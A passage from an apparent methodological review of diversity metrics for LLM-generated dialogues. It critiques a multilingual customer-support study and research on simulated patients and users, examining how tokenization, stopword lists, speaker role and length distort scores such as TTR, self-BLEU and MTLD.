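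Lemmatizing the Spanish side removed 43% of its types and lowered its TTR to 0.06. When the researchers split the words of both languages into their parts, the order reversed, and Spanish had the higher TTR (0.023, against 0.012 for Nahuatl). Nahuatl's high whole-word TTR therefore came from the many ways it combines a fairly small stock of parts.

Gutierrez-Vasques and Mijangos used parallel texts because TTRs from different languages are comparable only if the texts have roughly the same content. Oh and Pellegrino point out that parallel texts are usually translations, which makes them more comparable but less natural.

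Çöltekin and Rama (2022), in *What do complexity measures measure?*, calculated TTR on random samples of 20,000 tokens from 63 annotated text collections. Estonian ranked near the top, between two Finnish collections, while Hungarian was in the middle and English near the bottom. If inflection is the main influence on TTR in a set of dialogues, Estonian and Finnish should have about the same TTR, and Hungarian a lower one.

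### Six models and one set of prompts

Chung and Freienthal calculated all four metrics on customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. They mainly wanted to find out whether a language model that rates dialogues ranks the generators in the same order in each language. They used the diversity scores to check beforehand that the dialogues were comparable.

Six models dating from 2023 to 2025 generated 10,000 dialogues per language. Each prompt asked for a complete conversation between a customer and a company called Klaus. A program filled in the industry (more than 40 options), the customer's problem (20 options, such as tracking a refund), the channel, the agent's experience, whether the agent was a human or a bot, and the number of messages. The settings came from the same distributions in every language. Dialogues had 4, 8, 12 or 16 messages, and 40% had 4.

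The settings allow more than 25,000 combinations, so few prompts within any one language would have been identical. The dialogues are not translations of one another, so the three sets are less closely matched than parallel texts would be.

The table lists the scores in the order Estonian / Finnish / Hungarian. Self-BLEU is for full dialogues.

| Model | TTR | MATTR | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
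| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.80 / 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.81 / 0.68 / 0.71 | 0.10 / 0.19 / 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.73 / 0.59 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.68 / 0.72 | 0.12 / 0.19 / 0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.67 / 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.67 / 0.55 / 0.59 | 0.14 / 0.30 / 0.35 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.80 / 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.70 / 0.76 | 0.07 / 0.21 / 0.23 |
| Command-R | 0.74 / 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.67 / 0.72 | 0.07 / 0.11 / 0.31 |
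| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.45 | 0.48 / 0.45 / 0.49 | 0.05 / 0.24 / 0.29 |

With every model, Estonian has the highest TTR and the lowest self-BLEU. It also has the highest MATTR, except with Llama 3.1 8B, which scores 0.01 higher in Hungarian. Chung and Freienthal write that these patterns "likely reflect morphological complexity differences rather than generation quality variance".

### Why inflection is an unlikely explanation

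Before calculating the scores, the researchers removed most of the inflection by lemmatizing the texts and filtered out stopwords. If the lemmatizers worked, "talossa" and "talosta" counted as the same word.

Some differences survive lemmatization. Çöltekin and Rama note that it strips inflection but leaves words formed by derivation and compounding. In one of the printed dialogues, an Estonian customer asks about a "tühistamistasu" (cancellation fee), which is one word and one lemma. Finnish also writes this as one word, so compounding doesn't obviously favour Estonian. But when Çöltekin and Rama measured the entropy of lemmas (how evenly a text spreads its words over different lemmas), Estonian ranked above both Finnish collections and the Hungarian one. The collections contain different kinds of text, so this may not be a difference between the languages themselves.

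Even if lemmatization had failed completely in all three languages, inflection would not explain why Estonian's average MATTR in the dialogues is 0.09 higher than Finnish's. In *Complexity trade-off in agglutinative languages*, Li calculated MATTR with a 500-word window, first for word forms and then for lemmas. The difference between the two, which measures how much variety inflection adds, was 0.168 in Estonian, 0.167 in Finnish and 0.130 in Hungarian.

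Inflection doesn't explain the Finnish and Hungarian scores either. Hungarian has the higher MATTR with all six models, although inflection adds less variety there than in Finnish. It also has the higher self-BLEU with all six. Inflection would push the two scores in opposite directions, so it can't be why both are higher in Hungarian. Both could be higher if Hungarian dialogues use more varied words within each conversation but share more phrases across conversations. That difference would come from what the models wrote or how the researchers processed it.

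### Different tools for each language

Processing is a plausible cause because it differed by language. Chung and Freienthal lemmatized Estonian with EstNLTK, and Finnish and Hungarian with Stanza, and each language had its own stopword list.

Stopword lists can change the scores a lot. Dialogue A has a TTR of 0.88. Removing "how", "can", "i", "you", "my", "is", "am" and "will" leaves seven words, all different, and raises the TTR to 1.00. If the list lacked "i", ten tokens and eight types would remain, for a TTR of 0.80.

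Self-BLEU is even more sensitive to stopword removal. Dialogues A and B had a BLEU of 0.83 before the stopwords were removed. Each now has seven words, and only the middle one differs, so they share no 4-gram and their BLEU without smoothing is 0. This makes the low values in the table hard to compare with the 0.71 to 0.84 that De Timmerman and colleagues found for continuations of one conversation.

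Counting punctuation as tokens could also lower TTR. For example, an Estonian dialogue with 56 types in 80 tokens has a TTR of 0.70. If the program for another language also counted 16 full stops, commas and question marks, an otherwise identical dialogue would have 59 types in 96 tokens, and its TTR would be 0.61. This drop of 0.09 is most of the difference between the Estonian average of 0.70 and the Finnish average of 0.58.

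Alternatively, EstNLTK may have left many Estonian words inflected while Stanza worked well. Li's figures suggest that inflection left in only one language could produce a MATTR gap as large as the one observed. These explanations are inferred from the printed scores, but the researchers released their code and dialogues, so someone could test them by counting the tokens and types that remain in each language after each step.

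#### Signs that the dialogues were short

Mixtral's TTR equals its MATTR in each of the three languages, and their standard deviations match too. This would happen if nearly all its dialogues had fewer than 100 tokens left after stopword removal, because the MATTR window was 100 tokens and some programs return the plain TTR for shorter texts. Mixtral's MATTR would then be affected by length, as TTR is. Such short texts are quite likely, since 40% of the dialogues have four messages.

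MATTR normally exceeds TTR when texts are longer than the window. For the other models, the average difference is 0.01 in Estonian, 0.04 in Finnish and 0.06 in Hungarian. The Estonian dialogues therefore probably had the fewest tokens left to count, which would raise their TTR.

Length is unlikely to explain the whole gap. With the β of 0.79 estimated earlier from the Hausa dialogues, the Finnish dialogues would have to be about 2.4 times as long as the Estonian ones for TTR to fall from 0.70 to 0.58. The number of messages had the same distribution in both languages, so a ratio that large would be surprising.

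Human dialogues in each language, processed with the same tools, would be a better reference point. If real Estonian support conversations also had a TTR 0.12 above real Finnish ones, the gap would provide no information about the models.

### Errors that count as variety

Mixtral has the highest TTR in Finnish and Hungarian and ties with GPT-4.1 mini for the highest in Estonian, at 0.80. But its Estonian is poor. GPT-5 mini rated 100 dialogues per model and language, and gave Mixtral's Estonian an average of 1.63 out of 4 for grammar, compared with 3.17 for GPT-4.1 mini. A score of 1 means that errors make parts of the text hard to understand, and 2 means that the text has errors but is understandable overall.

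Language errors can raise TTR because each new misspelling or invented word counts as a new type. A lemmatizer can't reliably trace such words back to a lemma, so a customer who spells "parcel" in three ways may appear to have used three words. Three native speakers checked 100 of the Estonian dialogues and found invented words, some of which made a whole conversation incomprehensible. The paper doesn't link these cases to Mixtral, so the claim that errors inflated Mixtral's score is an inference.

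Errors don't always raise TTR. Llama 3.1 8B had almost the same grammar rating in Estonian as Mixtral, 1.61, but the lowest TTR of all, 0.48. A model that is weak in a language may produce invented words, which raise TTR, or repeat a small set of words, which lowers it.

Could errors also explain why Estonian scores higher than Finnish? The judge did rate every model's grammar lower in Estonian. But the models whose grammar suffered most didn't gain the most variety:

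| Model | Grammar, Finnish | Grammar, Estonian | TTR, Estonian minus Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.32 | 1.63 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.03 | 2.39 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22 | 1.61 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.51 | 3.17 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.18 | 3.04 | 0.14 |
| Command-R | 1.61 | 1.50 | 0.10 |

Claude Sonnet 4's grammar was only slightly worse in Estonian, yet its TTR was 0.14 higher. Estonian scores are higher even for models that write fairly correct Estonian, which again suggests that the processing is the cause.

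The judge's ratings are also uncertain. Its fluency ratings for Estonian average 1.64 out of 3 over the six models, while native speakers' ratings averaged 2.11. The judge may have been too strict, or the speakers may have seen a better selection of dialogues. The speakers agreed with one another only fairly well, with a κ of 0.32 for fluency, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

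### Agents repeat themselves more than customers

Chung and Freienthal also calculated self-BLEU separately for everything the agents wrote and everything the customers wrote. The cells show agent / customer:

| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.11 | 0.20 / 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.19 / 0.12 | 0.19 / 0.13 | 0.25 / 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.26 / 0.25 | 0.34 / 0.18 | 0.36 / 0.25 |
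| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.15 / 0.15 | 0.22 / 0.15 | 0.20 / 0.16 |
| Command-R | 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.10 / 0.07 | 0.33 / 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.43 / 0.43 | 0.24 / 0.12 | 0.28 / 0.18 |

The agents score higher in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and language and tie in the other two, both in Estonian. This is the most consistent result in the study. It compares speakers in the same language, so it doesn't depend on whether EstNLTK and Stanza work equally well.

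The prompt is probably a large part of the reason. The agent must greet the customer, address them by name, show empathy, write correctly and use a professional tone. Customers are given a problem to raise but not told how to raise it. In both Estonian exchanges printed in the paper, the agent opens with "Tere päevast" ("good day") and ends the greeting by asking how they can help today, although one company sells sports equipment and the other mobile phones.

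The gap therefore doesn't show that the models are worse at varying agents' turns than customers' turns. Real agents often follow scripts too, so some repetition is realistic. To see what the models do by themselves, a researcher could generate a second set without the instructions about greetings and tone, or leave out each agent's first message before scoring.

Turn length might also contribute. Agents have to greet, sympathise and explain, so they probably write longer turns than customers, and longer turns tend to raise self-BLEU. The study doesn't report turn length for either speaker.

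A single score for full dialogues hides the difference between agents and customers. In GPT-4.1 mini's Finnish set, the agents and the full dialogues both score 0.19, while the customers score 0.11. A developer who wanted more varied customers might look at the full-dialogue score and change the wrong part of the prompt.

#### An unexplained result in Estonian

For Llama 3.1 8B in Estonian, self-BLEU is 0.43 for both agents and customers but only 0.05 for full dialogues. This set is the least repetitive of all 18 by the full-dialogue score, but the most repetitive by the agent and customer scores. The paper doesn't comment on this.

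The three scores should be much closer together. A full dialogue consists of the agent's and the customer's turns, so the only n-grams it adds are the few that cross a change of speaker. In Finnish and Hungarian, the full-dialogue score is always within 0.04 of the agent score.

A program that failed to separate the speakers properly could have caused the discrepancy, for example by reducing many turns to a few words. This might also explain why both speakers have exactly the same score. A typing error or a different number of dialogues could also be the cause. The standard deviation of TTR for this set is 0.18, the largest in the study, which is another sign that something was wrong with it. Some of the dialogues were evidently much more repetitive than others.

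The problem may extend to the other Estonian scores. The Estonian full score is below the agent score for every model, by 0.04 to 0.12 for the remaining five. Nothing similar happens in the other languages.

The claim that Estonian dialogues repeat less rests on the self-BLEU scores for full dialogues, which average 0.09 in Estonian and 0.21 in Finnish. Scores for the agent's turns alone average 0.21 in both languages. Scores for the customer's turns are higher in Estonian with four of the six models, equal with one and lower with one. Inflection would break up n-grams in each speaker's turns as well as in the full dialogue, so it can't explain why only the full-dialogue score is lower. The low Estonian scores more likely come from how the researchers calculated the full-dialogue score in that language.

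### What similar embeddings show about content

The fourth metric, intra-model similarity, barely varies. Its values, again in the order Estonian / Finnish / Hungarian, are:

| Model | Intra-model similarity |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.93 / 0.92 / 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.94 / 0.93 / 0.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.91 / 0.91 / 0.90 |
| Command-R | 0.92 / 0.91 / 0.89 |
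| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.93 / 0.93 / 0.93 |

Chung and Freienthal conclude that content quality is comparable across languages despite the differences in wording. Embedding similarity can't show this, because it compares dialogues from the same model in the same language, and incoherent dialogues can be as uniform as good ones. In Estonian, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B both have a similarity of 0.93, but the judge rated coherence at 2.99 out of 3 for GPT-4.1 mini and 2.34 for Llama 3.1 8B.

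The values are also close together because the embeddings come from a multilingual E5 model, and models in this family give even unrelated texts a high similarity. The texts here are related, since all of them are support conversations with a company named Klaus. One would therefore expect scores of about 0.9 in every language, almost regardless of what the customers ask about.

To test whether the content matches across languages, the researchers could check whether each Estonian dialogue is closer to a Finnish dialogue generated from the same settings than to one generated from different settings. They could use E5 for this directly because it is multilingual. They would still need quality ratings to tell whether the content is equally good.

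The similarity values are ordinary cosines, so higher values mean less diversity, although the paper's appendix treats them as meaning more. If the researchers had subtracted the cosine from 1, the average cosine between support dialogues would be 0.07, far outside the range that E5 produces. The results for Llama 3.3 70B also fit the ordinary reading, because it has the highest or joint-highest similarity in each language and the highest self-BLEU for full dialogues, which also indicates low diversity. A reader who followed the appendix would mistake it for the most varied model.

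#### How much of the prompt reaches the dialogue

Another part of the study bears more directly on content. Chung and Freienthal asked judge models to read the dialogues and guess the settings in the prompt. With Finnish dialogues, six judges gave these results:

| Setting | Options | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | 2 | 55% to 57% |
| Human agent or bot | 2 | about 57% |
| Agent's experience | 2 | 48% to 51% |
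| Customer's problem | 20 | 19% to 22% |
| Industry | more than 40 | 9% to 11% |

The first three settings left almost no trace, as the judges did about as well as random guessing, which would be right half the time. The channel was unlikely to show because the prompt always began by asking for a chat conversation, even when the channel was email. The judges did better than chance on the problem and the industry but were still usually wrong.

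The researchers attribute the low accuracy to ambiguous labels, and the options do include near-duplicates such as "gaming" and "games", or "check invoice" and "get invoice". Some of the errors will come from confusing these similar labels. Even so, the number of combinations overstates the variety here, as it did with Stolte and Fetzer's medical form. Three of the settings multiply the number of possible prompts by eight, but a reader could hardly tell the resulting dialogues apart.

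### Whether the metrics rank the models consistently

The paper's abstract states that lexical diversity, surface similarity and semantic similarity are stable across languages. This can't mean that the scores themselves stay the same, because the researchers describe systematic differences between the languages in the main text. It can mean that the models keep the same order. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which compares the order of every pair of models in two languages:

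τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Six models make 15 pairs. If 12 pairs were in the same order in two languages and 3 were in the opposite order, Kendall's τ would be (12 − 3)/15, or 0.6. A value of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means half the pairs are in the opposite order.

The appendix lists τ only for the judge's ratings, such as grammar and coherence, and not for any of the four diversity metrics. The values below use the published averages, with the usual correction for ties:

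| Score | Estonian and Finnish | Estonian and Hungarian | Finnish and Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTR | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| MATTR | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Self-BLEU, full dialogues | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Intra-model similarity | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

TTR and embedding similarity rank the models in roughly the same order in each language, so the abstract is right about those two metrics. MATTR is less consistent. Self-BLEU is unstable, only partly because of the strange Estonian result for Llama 3.1 8B. Without that model, the three τ values for self-BLEU are 0.44, 0.32 and 0.11. Each τ is imprecise because there are so few models, but the contrast between self-BLEU and TTR is large.

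Command-R is responsible for much of the disagreement between Finnish and Hungarian. It has the lowest self-BLEU of the six models in Finnish, at 0.11, and the second-highest in Hungarian, at 0.31. Longer Hungarian dialogues may partly explain this, since its MATTR exceeds its TTR by 0.12 in Hungarian, more than for any other set, compared with 0.03 in Finnish. The Hungarian dialogues also have the lowest embedding similarity in the study, which suggests they are varied even though their self-BLEU suggests repetition. Reading a sample would show whether the model reused stock phrases across very different problems.

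#### The argument about the judge

Chung and Freienthal use the stability of the diversity metrics to support their main conclusion. They reason that if the dialogues are comparable across languages but the judge ranks the models differently, the judge must be unreliable. For coherence, they report a τ of −0.06 between Estonian and Hungarian and −0.17 between Finnish and Hungarian. The appendix has different values for the same pairs, −0.14 and 0.28.

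Neither set of values fits the average coherence ratings that they publish:

| Model | Estonian | Finnish | Hungarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.99 | 2.97 | 2.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.98 | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.93 | 2.89 | 2.94 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2.72 | 2.81 | 2.79 |
| Command-R | 2.56 | 2.64 | 2.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.34 | 2.62 | 2.63 |

The judge's coherence ratings put the models in almost the same order in all three languages. Only the top two and the bottom two models ever change places, which gives a τ of 0.83 to 0.87. The ratings may still be wrong in every language, but by the published averages they are at least as stable as TTR and much more stable than self-BLEU.

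## Simulated patients and the effect of speaker role

A diversity score for a whole dialogue combines the words of two speakers with different habits, and the speaker who talks more affects it more. In dialogue A, the agent speaks 13 of the 17 tokens and has a type-token ratio (TTR) of 0.85. The customer's four words are all different, so the customer's TTR is 1.00. The TTR of the whole dialogue is 0.88, much closer to the agent's.

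Mixing speakers can also hide repetition. Suppose a patient answers "i don't know" to every question, and the therapist asks each question in ten new words. In the patient's turns alone, a window of 10 tokens contains only three types, so the moving-average TTR (MATTR) is 0.30. In the full dialogue, the therapist's questions separate the answers, so no window of 10 contains the same word twice and the MATTR is 1.00.

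The right amount of variety depends on the role too. People with depression often repeat words or ideas and give short answers, and a customer-service agent follows a procedure. Zhou and colleagues print two versions of one task, and in both the agent asks for the name, ZIP code and order number in the same words. Rewording that request for each customer would raise a diversity score without helping anyone. Evaluators should therefore compare each speaker's score with the scores of people in the same role.

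### Simulated patients with depression

In *PSI-Bench*, Hoang, Mehri and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for patients with depression. Most real therapy sessions can't be used for privacy reasons, so they used 1,398 acted or crowdsourced conversations (475 counselling transcripts and 923 typed chats between crowdworkers). For each conversation, a simulator received a profile of the person seeking help and played that person in a new conversation, with another model as the counsellor.

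Seven models each ran in two simulators. PATIENT-Ψ gives the model a structured description of the patient's thoughts, beliefs, emotions and behaviour. Roleplay-doh gives the model rules based on expert feedback, then makes it check its replies against those rules and revise them.

The researchers measured lexical diversity with MTLD, the mean number of tokens before the running TTR falls to 0.72. They scored only the patient's messages. Where a cell has two values, they are for PATIENT-Ψ / Roleplay-doh:

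| Patients | Words per message | Mean MTLD | Standard deviation | MTLD, all conversations joined | Wasserstein distance from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18 | 66.3 | 23.8 | 57.5 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 142 / 215 | 58.1 / 66.5 | 7.4 / 6.9 | 57.2 / 65.6 | 14.4 / 13.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 144 / 123 | 74.1 / 72.0 | 7.1 / 7.6 | 73.5 / 71.6 | 15.2 / 14.1 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81 / 127 | 83.0 / 93.5 | 9.4 / 9.8 | 83.0 / 93.2 | 19.1 / 28.0 |
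| Qwen2.5 72B | 64 / 82 | 87.1 / 94.3 | 9.5 / 9.7 | 87.5 / 94.6 | 22.1 / 28.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 109 / 239 | 94.7 / 105.0 | 8.8 / 9.3 | 95.0 / 105.1 | 29.1 / 38.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98 / 92 | 100.4 / 108.1 | 8.1 / 9.3 | 100.9 / 109.6 | 34.6 / 41.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 121 / 319 | 106.2 / 118.1 | 9.3 / 9.0 | 106.6 / 118.4 | 40.0 / 51.8 |

In 13 of the 14 combinations, the simulated patients had a higher mean MTLD than people, though in one case by only 0.2. Their scores were also much closer together, with standard deviations of 6.9 to 9.8 compared with 23.8 for people, so nearly all the simulated patients used varied words to about the same degree.

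#### How much of the spread comes from length

Some of the spread in the human scores is probably noise, because MTLD averages over stretches of text, and an average over the few stretches in a short text varies more by chance. Ten human messages of 18 words contain fewer than three stretches of average length, while ten messages from the wordiest simulator contain about 27. Hoang and colleagues excluded conversations with fewer than 100 patient tokens, which removes only the worst cases.

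Chance doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. The wordiest simulator's conversations contain almost four times as many stretches as the briefest simulator's. If chance alone caused the spread, this should halve it, but the spread was only about 30% smaller relative to the mean. The human set also mixes spoken transcripts with typed chats, which may widen its spread. Cutting the simulated conversations to the length of the human ones would make the comparison fairer.

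Message length also distorts other counts. The researchers looked for signs of depression such as hesitations, words for low mood, and absolute terms like "always". At least one sign appeared in 34% of human messages and 93% of those from Qwen3 in PATIENT-Ψ, although the rates per 1,000 tokens were similar (23.6 and 22.3). If these signs occurred at random at the human rate, 35% of 18-word messages and 85% of 81-word messages would contain at least one. Most of the gap therefore comes from longer messages.

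### Why the joined human conversations score lower

When Hoang and colleagues joined all the human patients' messages into one text, MTLD fell from an average of 66.3 to 57.5. It barely changed for the simulated patients. Hoang and colleagues tentatively suggest that human patients share some vocabulary, unlike simulated patients.

The spread of the human scores is a more likely explanation. Suppose two patients say 120 words each, one with an MTLD of 40 and the other with an MTLD of 120. Their average is 80. The joined text has 240 words and four stretches, three from the first patient and one from the second, so its MTLD is 60. The joined score is below the average even if the patients have no words in common, because the more repetitive patient contributes more stretches.

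For many conversations of equal length, the joined score is approximately

mean · (1 − (standard deviation / mean)²)

This gives a predicted score of 57.8 for the human patients, close to the measured 57.5. The predicted drop for the simulated patients is about one point because their scores vary little.

The joined score would hardly fall even if all the simulated patients used the same favourite phrases. A stretch of about 60 tokens rarely covers more than two patients, so a word that recurs in every conversation usually falls into separate stretches. Counting the words that pairs of patients share in samples of equal length would test directly for shared vocabulary.

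### Comparing whole distributions

Llama 3.1 8B in Roleplay-doh has a mean MTLD of 66.5, only 0.2 above the human mean. However, the Wasserstein distance shows that the distribution of its patients' scores is further from the human distribution than the difference in means suggests.

This distance measures how far, on average, you would have to move the scores in one set to turn it into the other. If both sets have the same number of scores, you sort each set, pair the scores in order and average the absolute differences. Suppose three people score 40, 60 and 100, and three simulated patients score 66, 67 and 67. Both means are 66.7, but the paired differences are 26, 7 and 33, so the distance is 22.

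For Llama 3.1 8B in Roleplay-doh, the distance is 13.8. Two normal distributions with the same mean and the standard deviations in the table would be 13.5 apart, so the narrow spread accounts for nearly all of the distance. In PATIENT-Ψ, the same model's mean is 8.2 points too low, but the distance is only slightly larger, at 14.4.

A Wasserstein distance doesn't show whether simulated patients are too similar or too varied, so it is best reported with the mean and standard deviation. *PSI-Bench* also converts the distance to a scale from 0 to 100 on which the simulator furthest from people gets 0, so adding an even worse simulator would raise the diversity scores of all the others.

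### From negative to positive feeling

Word counts don't show how a patient's feelings develop, because reordering the messages leaves the counts unchanged. Hoang and colleagues had a language model label each patient message as positive, negative or neutral. Its labels matched the majority judgment of mental health professionals 85% of the time.

The simulated patients' messages were mostly negative at first, but by the fourth turn the share of positive messages was rising quickly. Human patients were less uniform. Their negative messages never dominated, the share of positive ones rose modestly and then fell, and 30% to 50% of patients were neutral at any turn. Simulated patients were hardly ever neutral after the first turn.

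A second set of labels recorded whether patients were stuck in a problem, starting to reflect on it, or seeing it in a new way. More than 40% of human patients were stuck throughout the first 16 turns, while simulated patients began to move on around turn 3. Gong and colleagues found similarly abrupt improvement in generated counselling sessions. A trainee who practises only with such patients could come to expect real patients to improve as abruptly.

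The counsellor may be partly responsible for this pattern, since the human patients talked to human counsellors and the simulated ones talked to a model that may offer solutions quickly. The pattern persisted with a second counsellor model trained on psychotherapists' preferences, but no human counsellor talked to the simulated patients.

#### What the clinicians judged

Twenty mental health professionals, in four groups of five, compared pairs of simulated conversations and chose the one in which the patient communicated more like a real person. The majority choice agreed with the *PSI-Bench* ranking in 92% of cases (κ = 0.82).

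That result is weaker than it looks, because the simulators in each pair were at least four ranks apart out of 14, which excluded close cases. The professionals also agreed only moderately with each other (κ = 0.43), and they had a human conversation to refer to while judging.

More importantly, the professionals saw only the first three patient messages of each conversation. That can be enough to notice that a patient is too wordy or polished, and they did criticise patients for being articulate and telling a "coherent story". But most of the shift to positive feeling comes after those messages, and comparing two conversations can't show that hundreds of patients are alike. The professionals' choices therefore support the overall ranking but not the measure of spread.

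### Low lexical diversity in other speakers

Depression may not explain the human patients' low MTLD. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, took 21 interviews in which people played patients with respiratory complaints and had ten models answer the same 1,095 clinician turns. These human patients had lower lexical diversity than every model, although their complaints were physical.

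Turn length can't explain this result for every model. People averaged 12.9 words per turn, GPT-4o 11.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.2, but both models used more varied words than people did. Part of the difference may come from interjections, including fillers and hesitations. People used 1.12 per turn, and all ten models used fewer.

Ordinary chatbot users' messages also have a low MTLD. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, collected about 1,000 conversations in which people asked a chatbot for help with tasks such as travel plans or job applications. These users' joined messages had an MTLD of 59.0, close to the 57.5 in *PSI-Bench*. Models prompted to act as users on the same tasks scored 112 to 153.

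The texts differ too much for the near match between 59.0 and 57.5 to mean much. Still, a high MTLD in a simulated patient seems to reflect a general difference between the model's writing and people's. Detecting an effect of depression would require a comparison group without depression in the same kind of conversation.

### Variety among simulated patients

Individual replies can seem human even when a set of patients is too uniform. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that readers identified simulated patients' replies less accurately than chance, but the human replies varied more in emotion.

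Symptoms can be too uniform as well. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models fill in psychiatric questionnaires as patients of a given severity, and compared them with real respondents who had the same total score, because the same total can come from different symptoms. For example, four answers can add up to 6 in many ways. The answers 3, 0, 3, 0 and 0, 3, 0, 3 differ by 12 points summed across the questions, while 2, 1, 2, 1 and 1, 2, 1, 2 differ by only 4.

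By this measure, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents. On a depression questionnaire, models with high total scores reported every symptom except suicidal thoughts in at least 99% of responses, and on an anxiety questionnaire they reported every symptom just as often. Only 47% to 62% of real respondents with the same totals did so.

A prompt that names one of four severities contains at most 2 bits (log₂ 4) of information about the patient. Any further difference between patients must come from chance in the model's answers. When the models instead received a real person's symptom profile and put it into words in an interview, half to two-thirds of the missing variation returned. An MTLD score would not have revealed the missing variation, because a patient can describe the same nine symptoms in varied language.

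#### Patients with the same disorder

*DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated patient a symptom profile, with 15 patients for each of 23 psychiatric disorders. Before the interview, a model describes how each patient experiences each symptom, based on the patient's background and a stressful event. The simulator then reveals a symptom only when the doctor asks about it.

They then tested whether patients with one disorder all talk alike by comparing sets of 15 patients who had the same disorder with sets of 15 who each had a different one. Every set had 150 conversations and 500 utterances, so sample size can't explain the differences. In every row, higher values mean more variety. The Vendi score is an effective number of different texts.

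| Score | Different disorders | Same disorder | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-2 | 0.404 | 0.357 | 88% |
| Distinct-3 | 0.676 | 0.619 | 92% |
| 1 minus self-BLEU | 0.454 | 0.397 | 87% |
| Vendi score, n-grams | 319.1 | 297.5 | 93% |
| Vendi score, embeddings | 51.1 | 39.8 | 78% |

The embedding score fell most, as expected, since patients with the same disorder have similar symptoms to talk about. Shin and colleagues conclude from the small drops that these patients don't follow a template.

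The test can detect only templates specific to one disorder. If all 345 patients used the same stock phrases, both kinds of set would be equally repetitive, and the share kept would be close to 100%. The researchers didn't compare the diversity scores with those of human patients, so it is unclear whether even the higher scores are high enough.

Using two models to play the patients also added some variety. With both GPT 5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, 1 minus self-BLEU was 0.397. It fell to 0.338 in sets with only GPT 5.6 Terra and to 0.374 in sets with only Gemini 3.1 Pro. A developer who uses a single model can expect the lower values.

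### Simulated customers

Models also write too much when they play customers rather than patients. Zhou and colleagues counted a turn as short if it had at most three words and as polite if it contained a word such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry". GPT-4o's turns were polite far more often than people's and short far less often. In one task, the agent asked for a name and ZIP code, and the human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences and apologized for not remembering the order number.

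The researchers measured how well a simulator matched people on each habit with

2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is the model's rate and H is the human rate. GPT-4o's match is 0.48 for politeness (49.0% of turns, compared with 15.3% for people) and 0.07 for short turns (1.0%, compared with 29.0%). The formula compares only averages, though. If every simulated customer were polite in exactly 15.3% of turns, the match would be perfect, even though some real customers are always polite and others never are. A Wasserstein distance between the customers' individual rates would detect the difference.

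Prompting GPT-5 mini to behave more like a person had mixed results. On 50 tasks, the researchers told it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But its share of uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and it showed no more emotion than before. Its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

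### Comparing what users do

Simulated users may match real ones in politeness or vocabulary but still behave differently. Mehri and colleagues used 5,000 real chatbot conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had a model describe how real and simulated users behaved without mentioning the topic. They embedded the descriptions, sorted them into 500 groups of similar behaviour and compared the share of real and simulated users in each group.

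The Jensen-Shannon divergence summarises these differences, and is 0 if the shares are the same in every group. Two sets of real users with similar goals had a divergence of 0.03 for coding and 0.02 for writing. The 24 simulators ranged from 0.25 to 0.61 for coding and from 0.41 to 0.66 for writing, so even the closest simulators were much further from real users than the two sets of real users were from each other.

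The groups also show which kinds of user are missing or too common, which a single diversity score can't. For coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, businesslike users who gave orders, and it produced too many enthusiastic ones who greeted the assistant and thanked it warmly. More variety would help only if it added the missing users. Adding more kinds of cheerful user would raise a diversity score but make the simulation worse.

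Liu and colleagues found that measures of behaviour and vocabulary can even give opposite results. UserLM, a model trained on real users' messages, had an MTLD of only 21.4 on their tasks, about a third of the human value, which indicates very repetitive wording. Yet it came closest to people in what users asked for and how they reacted to answers. To compare reactions, they added up the differences between the real and simulated shares of each type, such as praise or a request to try again, and halved the sum. The result was 6.7 percentage points for UserLM and 25 to 45 for the prompted models, which praised the chatbot far too often. UserLM had an advantage because its training data overlap with the test conversations.

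UserLM did much worse as an airline or shop customer. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, it scored 62.0 out of 100 for overall similarity to people, below GPT-4o's 71.2, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The agent serving it also succeeded less often than with human customers, which the researchers attribute to UserLM's limited ability to follow instructions for complex roles, not to more realistic behaviour. A simulator that resembles people in one role therefore needs to be compared with people again before it is used in another.
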